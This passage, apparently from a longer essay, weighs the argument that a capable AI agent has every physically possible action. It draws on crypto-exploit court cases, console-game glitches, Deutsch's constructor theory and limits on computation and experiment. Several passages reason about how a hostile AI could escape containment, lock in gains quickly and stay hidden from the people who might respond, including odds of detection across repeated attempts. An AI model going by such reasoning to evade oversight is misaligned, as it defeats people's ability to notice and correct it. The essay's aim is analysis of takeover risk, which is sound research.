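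The majority considered what Boonen had known and intended, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, as well as whether the programs had worked as written. He had lowered the fallback price twice, and the trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and never thought anyone was likely to pay that price. The result might have been different if he had designed the program to exploit a mistake he foresaw, or had learned of one later and let the program run to profit from it. The exchange's software couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because it would have recorded the same 13 trades in each. Although Quoine was technically able to rewrite its own ledger, it lost because it had no right to do so.

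Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of its token, then borrowed about $110 million in cryptocurrency against his inflated holdings. He called this a legal trading strategy. Mango's users voted to let him keep about $47 million, and not to seek a criminal investigation, if he returned the rest. The vote did not bind US federal prosecutors, who charged him that December. A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

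In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because Eisenberg had made no false statement to the platform. The platform's software calculated the value of his collateral automatically, the platform had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that pressing the "borrow" button created a duty to repay. He set aside the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the government would have to decide whether to retry those charges.

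The argument from the code also did not cover all of Eisenberg's trades. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the judge assessed his trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, not by what Mango's software allowed.

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal, arguing in a December 2025 brief that "borrow" plainly implies repaying and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest. They compared Mango's software to the programs banks use to approve loans. They added that people controlled the platform and could change or pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

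In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, both MIT graduates, took about $25 million in 12 seconds from traders who were using bots to exploit others through "sandwich attacks". In a sandwich attack, a bot sees that somebody is about to buy a currency, buys first to raise the price, and sells right after that person's purchase. The attack works only if the trades happen in an exact order, so many Ethereum users rely on MEV-Boost. This system hides each new batch of trades from the *validator*, the participant whose turn it is to add the batch to the ledger, until the validator has signed a commitment to it.

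The brothers ran validators and used their own trades to bait the bots. They then signed a commitment containing false information. MEV-Boost's relay, the program that holds the hidden trades, revealed the trades anyway. The brothers rearranged them so that the bots bought but could not sell as planned.

Prosecutors charged them with wire fraud and money laundering. The jury heard three weeks of evidence in 2025 and could not agree on a verdict. The jurors told the judge the case had put them under great emotional strain, and someone broke down in tears during deliberations, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026).

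On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers, so they will not face a second trial. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim, and she found none. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that the false information in the commitment had no effect on what the relay did. Clarke called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", according to Protos's *Code is Law: Judge acquits ‘MEV brothers’ over $25M Ethereum exploit* (2026). She compared the case with Eisenberg's, whose convictions Protos still described as overturned. She accepted that the brothers might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but did not decide whether they had acted morally or broken some other law.

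Both American judges applied a law that punishes lying and found no lie. Neither ruled that whatever code allows is lawful. That argument has also failed to keep a similar case from reaching a jury. Prosecutors accused a Maryland cybersecurity consultant of taking $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance. In July 2026 he told the judge that he had done nothing malicious with its code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. At the trial in September, his lawyer told the jury that the government couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", as Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports.

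### Is enforcement one more mechanic?

Someone who accepts premise 3 can read all this as support for it. On this reading, a law is only text until people act on it, and their actions are mechanics like any other. People have force, memory and discretion, so certain acts tend to bring the police. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes took a similar view in an 1897 lecture. He advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a bad man does, who cares only about what the courts will do to him and so needs to predict it. Such a man treats a crime as players treat a foul in the sports games that DeLeon described, as an available move that carries a penalty.

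On the other reading, anyone who gives this reply concedes the objection, because people who enforce rules can do things that no game console can. The Singapore judges examined a programmer's intentions. Ethereum's users changed the rules after the move, and DL News reports that another blockchain, Gnosis Chain, has also changed its software to recover $9 million lost in a hack. People can even punish a move that no text forbade, as when an employer dismisses someone or traders refuse to deal with a person they no longer trust. By contrast, *Super Mario World* shows its credits whatever the player's motive was, and the cartridge can't reverse that later.

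Criminal courts have less of this freedom than other enforcers. The US Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after they acted, and both American judges acquitted because the existing law did not fit the conduct. Ethereum's users had no statute to follow and did not have to give the attacker a hearing.

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that accounts like Holmes's leave out people who treat a rule as a reason to act. A judge who asks what the law requires, for example, is not trying to predict her own behaviour. This is a good objection to Holmes's account as a description of law, but an agent that only wants to know what will happen to it can accept the objection and still rely on prediction.

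Both readings fit the facts of these cases. Premise 3 is true in the sense that no law of nature enforces a contract. But it supports the argument about AI less than it seems to, because an agent that isn't bound by a fixed rulebook may still face people who respond to what it does. The players who spent a year looking for code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* had a program that never changed, while someone looking for a loophole in a market or a legal system can't count on the system staying the same, especially after using one.

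### Agents without fear and agents that need help

The threat of prison deters only those who want to avoid it, and an AI agent might not, but people can also enforce rules without relying on fear. Ethereum's users took back the ether without frightening the attacker or knowing who it was. Police can seize money, and a company can cancel an account or switch off a computer, whatever the agent wants.

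Such an agent would do best to make its gains final before anyone can respond. The DAO's attacker had to wait about four weeks, which gave thousands of people time to organise, while the Peraire-Buenos needed 12 seconds. Ethereum's users did not rewrite the ledger to undo those trades, and prosecutors did not bring charges until 13 months later. The agent would also have a reason to hide, since people can use their discretion only on what they notice.

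An agent that needs others to trade with it, work for it or keep its computers running has more to lose by breaking their rules. Much of what it might want exists only because people recognise it. Money is worth something because others accept it, and the DAO attacker's coins lost most of their value when people preferred a different ledger. Mason could get into the manager's office through a hole in the wall, but that wouldn't have made him the manager. An agent could deceive the people it depends on, like Gwern's visitor with a false badge, but it would have to keep up the deception for as long as it needed their help.

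## Does the absence of a rulebook give an agent every possible action?

No law of physics prevented Bill Mason from cutting through the hotel wall, but he also needed a drywall knife, the knowledge that the closet backed onto the manager's office, and a reason to think the contents were worth the risk of prison. Premise 3 of the argument about AI, that the physical world has mechanics and no rulebook, concerns only the laws of physics. Premise 4, the conclusion, is that a capable agent therefore has the full implemented action space. An agent would also need the necessary tools and knowledge to have that full space.

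### Four nested sets

An agent's actions fall into four sets, each inside the one before.

- *Possible* actions are those that no physical law forbids.
- *Reachable* actions are the possible ones that this agent could carry out with the body, tools and resources it has.
- *Known* actions are the reachable ones that the agent knows of, along with roughly what they would do.
- *Worthwhile* actions are the known ones that justify their cost in time, money and risk.

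Console games provide examples of actions that belong to one set but not to the next.

| Set | Action that goes no further | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Pulling out a cartridge at 520,000 miles per hour | No player's hand can move that fast |
| Reachable | Luring the Buzzy Beetle to Bowser in Minus World, before the discovery of code execution | Anyone with the disk version could have done it, but nobody knew that it helped |
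| Known | Taking control of *Battletoads* through open bus | It would take more work than anyone wants to do |

A self-enforcing rulebook, like a chess program's, would shrink the set of possible actions. The physical world has no such rulebook, so premise 3 is right that only physical law limits this set. But the lack of a rulebook doesn't give an agent any tools, knowledge or money. For about 40 years, nobody who owned the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* could make their console run their own code, although the console was capable of it.

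The boundaries between the sets can move. Decrazyo's circuit board made it possible to swap cartridges between cycles on a real console, and the year-long search for code execution turned a reachable action into a known one. A defender of premise 4 could therefore say that a capable agent is one that builds tools and learns quickly. That may be true, but it is a claim about the agent's speed and resources, and premise 3 covers neither. The agent's opponents also live in a world without a rulebook, so both sides have the same possible actions.

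### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch argues that knowledge can push these boundaries outward. Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019) describes his view that people with the right knowledge can achieve any physical transformation that the laws of physics don't forbid.

Deutsch argues for this in *Constructor Theory* (2012), which proposes restating physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. He calls an obstacle that prevents people from carrying out a transformation "parochial" if more knowledge or wealth would remove it. If the obstacle had to remain whatever anyone knew, that fact would be a law of nature, and the transformation would be impossible. A possible transformation therefore faces only parochial obstacles.

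The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* reads Deutsch's principle as a claim that the laws of nature are the only barrier to solving a problem once people know how. It offers this as an answer to the worry that the principle is a tautology, saying only that people who know how to solve a problem know how to solve it. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch told Horgan that the laws of nature are also the only barrier to creating that knowledge.

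For an agent with limited time, however, the parochial obstacles may be the whole problem. Deutsch separates performing a task from the preliminaries, such as building the equipment and obtaining the materials. He calls a task that includes them *pharaonic*, after the biblical pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions.

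One of Deutsch's examples is turning hydrogen into gold. To make a kilogram of gold from half a kilogram of hydrogen, someone would have to supply the missing half-kilogram as energy. By E = mc², that is at least 4.5 × 10^16 joules, or about 12.5 terawatt-hours. They would also need a particle accelerator. No law of physics forbids this, but no one with an ordinary electricity supply could do it.

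The condition about knowledge is just as demanding. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then try to refute them, so gaining knowledge takes tests as well as thought. Quillette also quotes Deutsch's view that people lived for tens of thousands of years, thinking and wanting things, while almost nothing improved. The laws of physics were the same then as now, so the same actions were possible for those people as for a modern engineer, but they knew hardly any of them.

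### Two frames and one second

An agent might look for the missing knowledge by trying everything, but the number of possible inputs grows quickly, even in a console game. A Nintendo Entertainment System controller has eight buttons, so two controllers provide 16 bits of input per frame, or 65,536 combinations. Over two frames, there are 2^32 combinations, about 4.3 billion.

OnehundredthCoin's 13-frame run of *Super Mario Bros. 3* used inputs on three frames, and he wanted to know if two would be enough. His program tried every possibility and found nothing better than the run he already had. This doesn't quite settle the question, because his emulator didn't imitate open bus, and he no longer remembers how accurate it was in other ways.

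Each extra frame multiplies the work by 65,536. If the two-frame search had taken an hour, longer searches at the same speed would take the times in this table.

| Frames of input | Combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 7.5 years |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 490,000 years |
| 60 (one second) | 2^960, or about 10^289 | About 10^275 years |

Faster computers hardly change this. A machine a billion times as fast would finish three frames in a quarter of a second and four frames in a little over four hours, but five frames would take it 32 years.

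Players find glitches in runs that last thousands of frames because they use the game's structure to avoid most of this search. For example, OnehundredthCoin's 17-microsecond run needed 19 numbers, each from 0 to 255. These could form about 6 × 10^45 sequences, but he had already used the game's disassembly to work out the right one, so he only had to find cartridges that contained those numbers. With 1,000 cartridges and 32,768 possible starting addresses, that would take at most about 620 million lookups, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. His search found 101,405 lists of cartridges that would work.

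Structure also lets a searcher skip differences that don't matter. If the game ignores a button during a fall, the searcher doesn't need to try each fall with and without it. In the hunt for code execution in *Super Mario Bros.*, such knowledge reduced the last mechanical search to 256 numbers.

A vast number of possible actions is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument about AI, because it doesn't protect a system from an agent that understands it or help an agent that doesn't. An agent's success depends on how much of the system's structure it can learn and how much effort that takes.

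### Physics has no known bugs

Glitch hunters rely on programmers' mistakes, and physics has no known mistakes. Dullien's definitions imply that a system nobody specified has no weird states. When physicists see something that the accepted laws rule out, and have a good explanation for it, they correct the laws. Such a discovery can be extremely useful. People once argued about whether aeroplanes and nuclear power were possible, as Deutsch points out, but aeroplanes work within the laws of physics.

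The usual reply is that an agent doesn't need bugs in physics because it can look for bugs in things people have designed, such as memory chips and tax codes. Nobody designed the human body, but its parts have functions that other living things often defeat. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes superbugs that acquire tails from viruses and use them as "keys" to jump between host species.

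This reply is right, but it weakens the argument it defends. Unlike a flaw in physics, which would work everywhere and which people couldn't repair, a flaw in a lock works only on locks of that kind. The agent has to study those locks to find it, and their owners can replace them. Whether the agent succeeds then depends on how well somebody built a particular lock, chip or institution, which the world's lack of a rulebook doesn't settle.

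If the universe were a simulation, it would have makers, an intended machine and perhaps weird states. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, people become fairly certain that they live in a simulation, but decide not to probe it for bugs in case they accidentally shut themselves down. Their caution is reasonable because they lack the safety of speedrunners, who can read a game's code, save its state and crash it without harm from outside the game. Someone inside a simulated universe could not read its code or save its state, and would probably crash along with it. They would also struggle to tell a bug from an undiscovered law of physics. The simulation idea therefore adds no action that anyone knows how to take.

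### Experiments that nobody can rewind

An agent has to try things to find a flaw in a lock, a cell or a company, and it can't reload a saved game after a mistake. A failed attempt can use up material, break equipment or alert someone. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being noticed, an agent that needs ten attempts has a 99% chance of finishing unnoticed, but one that needs 1,000 has a 37% chance.

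An agent can do some of its testing in a simulator instead, but only if the simulator includes everything that matters. OnehundredthCoin's program for *Super Mario Bros. 3* worked in his emulator but crashed on a real console, because the audio chip kept interrupting the processor. The console is one of the best-documented machines that hobbyists study, yet he still needed a real one to find out what he had left out.

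Laboratory science has a similar problem on a larger scale. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with about 15 million Gemini conversations and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that the bottleneck in their work was moving towards physical experiments and validation. According to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), about 44% said that their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages such as these in the past two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and, according to *AI in Science*, had shrunk for about 25%.

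Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Hall that this varies a great deal by field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a predicted protein function, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

The survey may overrepresent frequent AI users because the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, and most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. Scientists may also be running as many experiments as before, or more, with the backlog growing because ideas arrive even faster. The survey does show that making ideas easier to generate doesn't automatically make them easier to test. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, makes the related point that gains in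 some research tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered that study's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments an agent needs. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent made by Google DeepMind. Within two days, it gave him five hypotheses, ranking his team's first. In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring.

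Google DeepMind chose these examples to illustrate its own product, so we can't tell from them how often Co-Scientist is right. They do show that an AI can use published results to replace some trial and error. But Penadés recognised the right hypothesis only because his team had already done the experiments, and Peltz had to test all five drugs to learn which ones worked.

Robots can take over some of the testing. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far handle a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Robots also can't make cells grow faster. An agent with a thousand robots could run a thousand tests at once, but if each test depended on the result of the last, it would have to run them one at a time.

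### That Alien Message

Yudkowsky's story makes the most ambitious case that thought can replace experiment. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day, the stars begin to change in brightness, one per second, each by a factor of 256, and each change conveys one bit. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture. The second picture arrives ten years later.

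By the third picture, physicists have a good theory of the laws of the five-dimensional world in the pictures. Over thousands of years, they learn that the aliens who live there are running our universe as a simulation. The aliens are rather dim and think very slowly. People persuade them to provide internet access, then break into their computers and pay one of them to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The mixture produces tiny machines, which build better machines. The plan takes people half a billion years, which is only three days for the aliens.

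Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein didn't come close to using the evidence of his senses efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as one hypothesis, by the third frame. He accepts that evidence limits what can be deduced. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so picking out one of a million equally likely hypotheses should be expected to take at least about 20 bits. But a single photograph contains millions of bits. He argues that people who say deduction has a limit tend to assume, without giving a reason, that the limit is close to what humans can do.

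The story is a good warning against confident claims about what a superintelligence could not work out. It is less useful as a guide to any particular AI, because it gives its heroes so much time. They have half a billion years to think while three days pass for the other side, so they think about 60 billion times as fast. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a factor of 10,000. At that rate, three days would allow about 82 years of thought, which is a lot, but the people in the story would not get past the ninth picture.

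titotal disputes the claim about the apple, but also points out that it matters little in practice, because an AI with internet access can look up general relativity. What it can't look up is the state of a particular thing. Two blocks of silicon obey the same laws but behave differently if they contain different impurities. Nobody can work out how many fingers a stranger is holding up behind their back, even with a billion years to think about it. Yudkowsky's own limits allow for this, since he notes that a bit provides no information about anything it has no correlation with.

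Even the people in the story need more than thought. They read the aliens' physics papers, which contain results from experiments that others performed, and they need one of the aliens to mix the vials.

### Calculations that take too long

An agent that knows the relevant laws and all the facts of a case may still be unable to work out what will happen. titotal, who works in computational physics, illustrates this with the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle, the Schrödinger equation gives the exact band gap, but nobody can solve it exactly for most materials.

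The smallest repeating unit of a salt crystal has 28 electrons. If a computer represents space with ten positions in each of three directions, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. An exact description of the electrons needs a number for every combination of their positions, or 1,000^28 = 10^84 numbers, which is about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most common, *density functional theory*, tracks the density of electrons at each point in space instead of following each electron separately. It can handle hundreds of atoms, but the results contain errors. More accurate methods take longer, and the difference grows with the size of the problem. In titotal's example, a quick method takes one minute for 100 electrons and a more accurate one takes 100 minutes. For 10,000 electrons, the quick method takes about two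 years and the accurate one about 19,000 years. In *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, titotal writes that even the best methods can be wrong about a band gap by 10% or more, and that nobody knows how to prevent this.

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to a broader version of this argument. The writer Ramez Naam had suggested that the difficulty of designing an intelligence might grow with the square of its level. If so, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as those makers, or 70% of its own level, so the AI would never take off. Gwern objects that results about computational difficulty usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases of a general problem, which agents rarely need.

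The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, in which someone has to find the shortest route through a list of cities. As the list grows, the worst cases quickly become infeasible to solve. Yet researchers have found the shortest route through one list of 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also extremely hard to solve exactly, but programs play them better than any human without solving them, because a player only has to choose better moves than the opponent.

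An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may see less well than a person, but someone can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. Gwern's best example is code-breaking. Many codes are safe only as long as nobody can quickly factor very large numbers. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency had many other ways to read messages, such as intercepting computers in the post and planting devices in them, tapping cables, or stealing the keys.

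titotal asks whether an AI could guess someone's password on the first try after chatting with them for a week. It almost certainly couldn't, since it would need to model that person's mind and much of their past. But critics replied that an AI could look for a flaw in the computer that checks the password, and titotal agreed that this would be the smarter approach. A proof that one method would take too long doesn't apply to methods outside the model that the proof is about.

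These are good replies, but neither fully answers the point about band gaps. Mathematicians can calculate how far the world tour could be from the best route without visiting any cities, but physicists don't know how wrong an approximation of a band gap is until somebody measures a real sample, so the agent still has to do experiments. Anyone can also say of any failed plan that a cleverer agent would have found a different one. That may be true, but it gives no estimate of how likely the agent is to find one, or how long it would take.

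Errors matter more when a plan has many steps, as the one with the vials does. If a plan has five steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan works 59% of the time. If the agent has an independent, equally reliable backup method for each step, the chance rises to 95%. But it can use a backup only if it notices that the first method has failed and the failure hasn't ruined the materials or alerted anybody.

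### What AI can compute about materials

AI has made progress on such problems in materials science, most clearly in calculating the forces between atoms. Programs trained on many slow calculations can predict these forces quickly, so some studies that once needed a supercomputer now run on a laptop. At a conference titotal attended, a panel of three professors called machine learning "revolutionary" and "transformative" for the field, mainly because of this work.

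Other attempts did worse. In 2021, DeepMind published an improved version of density functional theory developed with machine learning. When other researchers tried it on a wider set of materials, it gave no answer for about 30% of them. Researchers announced that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made 43 new materials, but another team later concluded that none of them were new. The most accurate band gaps at titotal's conference came from a method without machine learning. Its average error was 0.07 electronvolts, which is about 6% of silicon's band gap of about 1.1 electronvolts.

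titotal wrote this before the current generation of AI models, which reason much better. More recent reports still describe a large gap between proposing a material and making it. According to Innovation News Network's *Accelerating materials innovation with AI*, a system called SCIGEN generated over 10 million candidate materials, of which a million passed a computer test for stability. Researchers made two of them in the laboratory and confirmed their magnetic behaviour. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), a survey of the field, blames the slow progress towards autonomous discovery on the lack of a system that connects AI to experimental results, and not on any weakness in the models.

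AI has done much better with proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts their shapes so well that two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a report from another conference, warns against expecting the same for materials, because proteins have convenient properties that materials lack. For example, the order of a protein's building blocks nearly determines its shape. Two problems that look equally hopeless in theory can therefore differ greatly in difficulty in practice, and researchers learned which was easier by trying both.

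### A weaker conclusion

Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 3, but a weaker claim withstands the objections. A capable agent in the physical world probably has some useful actions its opponents haven't listed. Results from games in which both sides choose from one fixed list may therefore underestimate what such an agent could do.

Anyone planning to contain a capable agent has good reason to expect that they have missed something. Evolved circuits used physical effects that nobody had specified, players found a way to run their own code in a game that experts thought they knew completely, and AI agents have broken into a network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. But the absence of a rulebook doesn't show whether what the planner missed is trivial or decisive.

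Humanity's odds against a hostile AI could depend heavily on how often the AI has a decisive action nobody foresaw. titotal won nine games out of ten against a Stockfish without its queen. If people had a comparable advantage over the AI but always lost when it had such an action, they would win about 86% of the time if it had one in 5% of contests, and 45% of the time if it had one in half of them. The 5% and 50% figures are only illustrations, and the chess games can't show which is closer to the truth because neither player could step outside the rules.

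The real figure would also vary by setting. It would depend on how many tests an agent needs before an unlisted action works, how many of those tests it can run in simulation, how soon people notice and respond, and whether defenders, who can use the same AI systems, find and repair flaws first. Researchers can measure some of this by giving agents systems that nobody has deliberately weakened, then counting the attempts that succeed and the tests each one took. They can repeat the exercise with defenders watching, or with a laboratory in place of a computer network.
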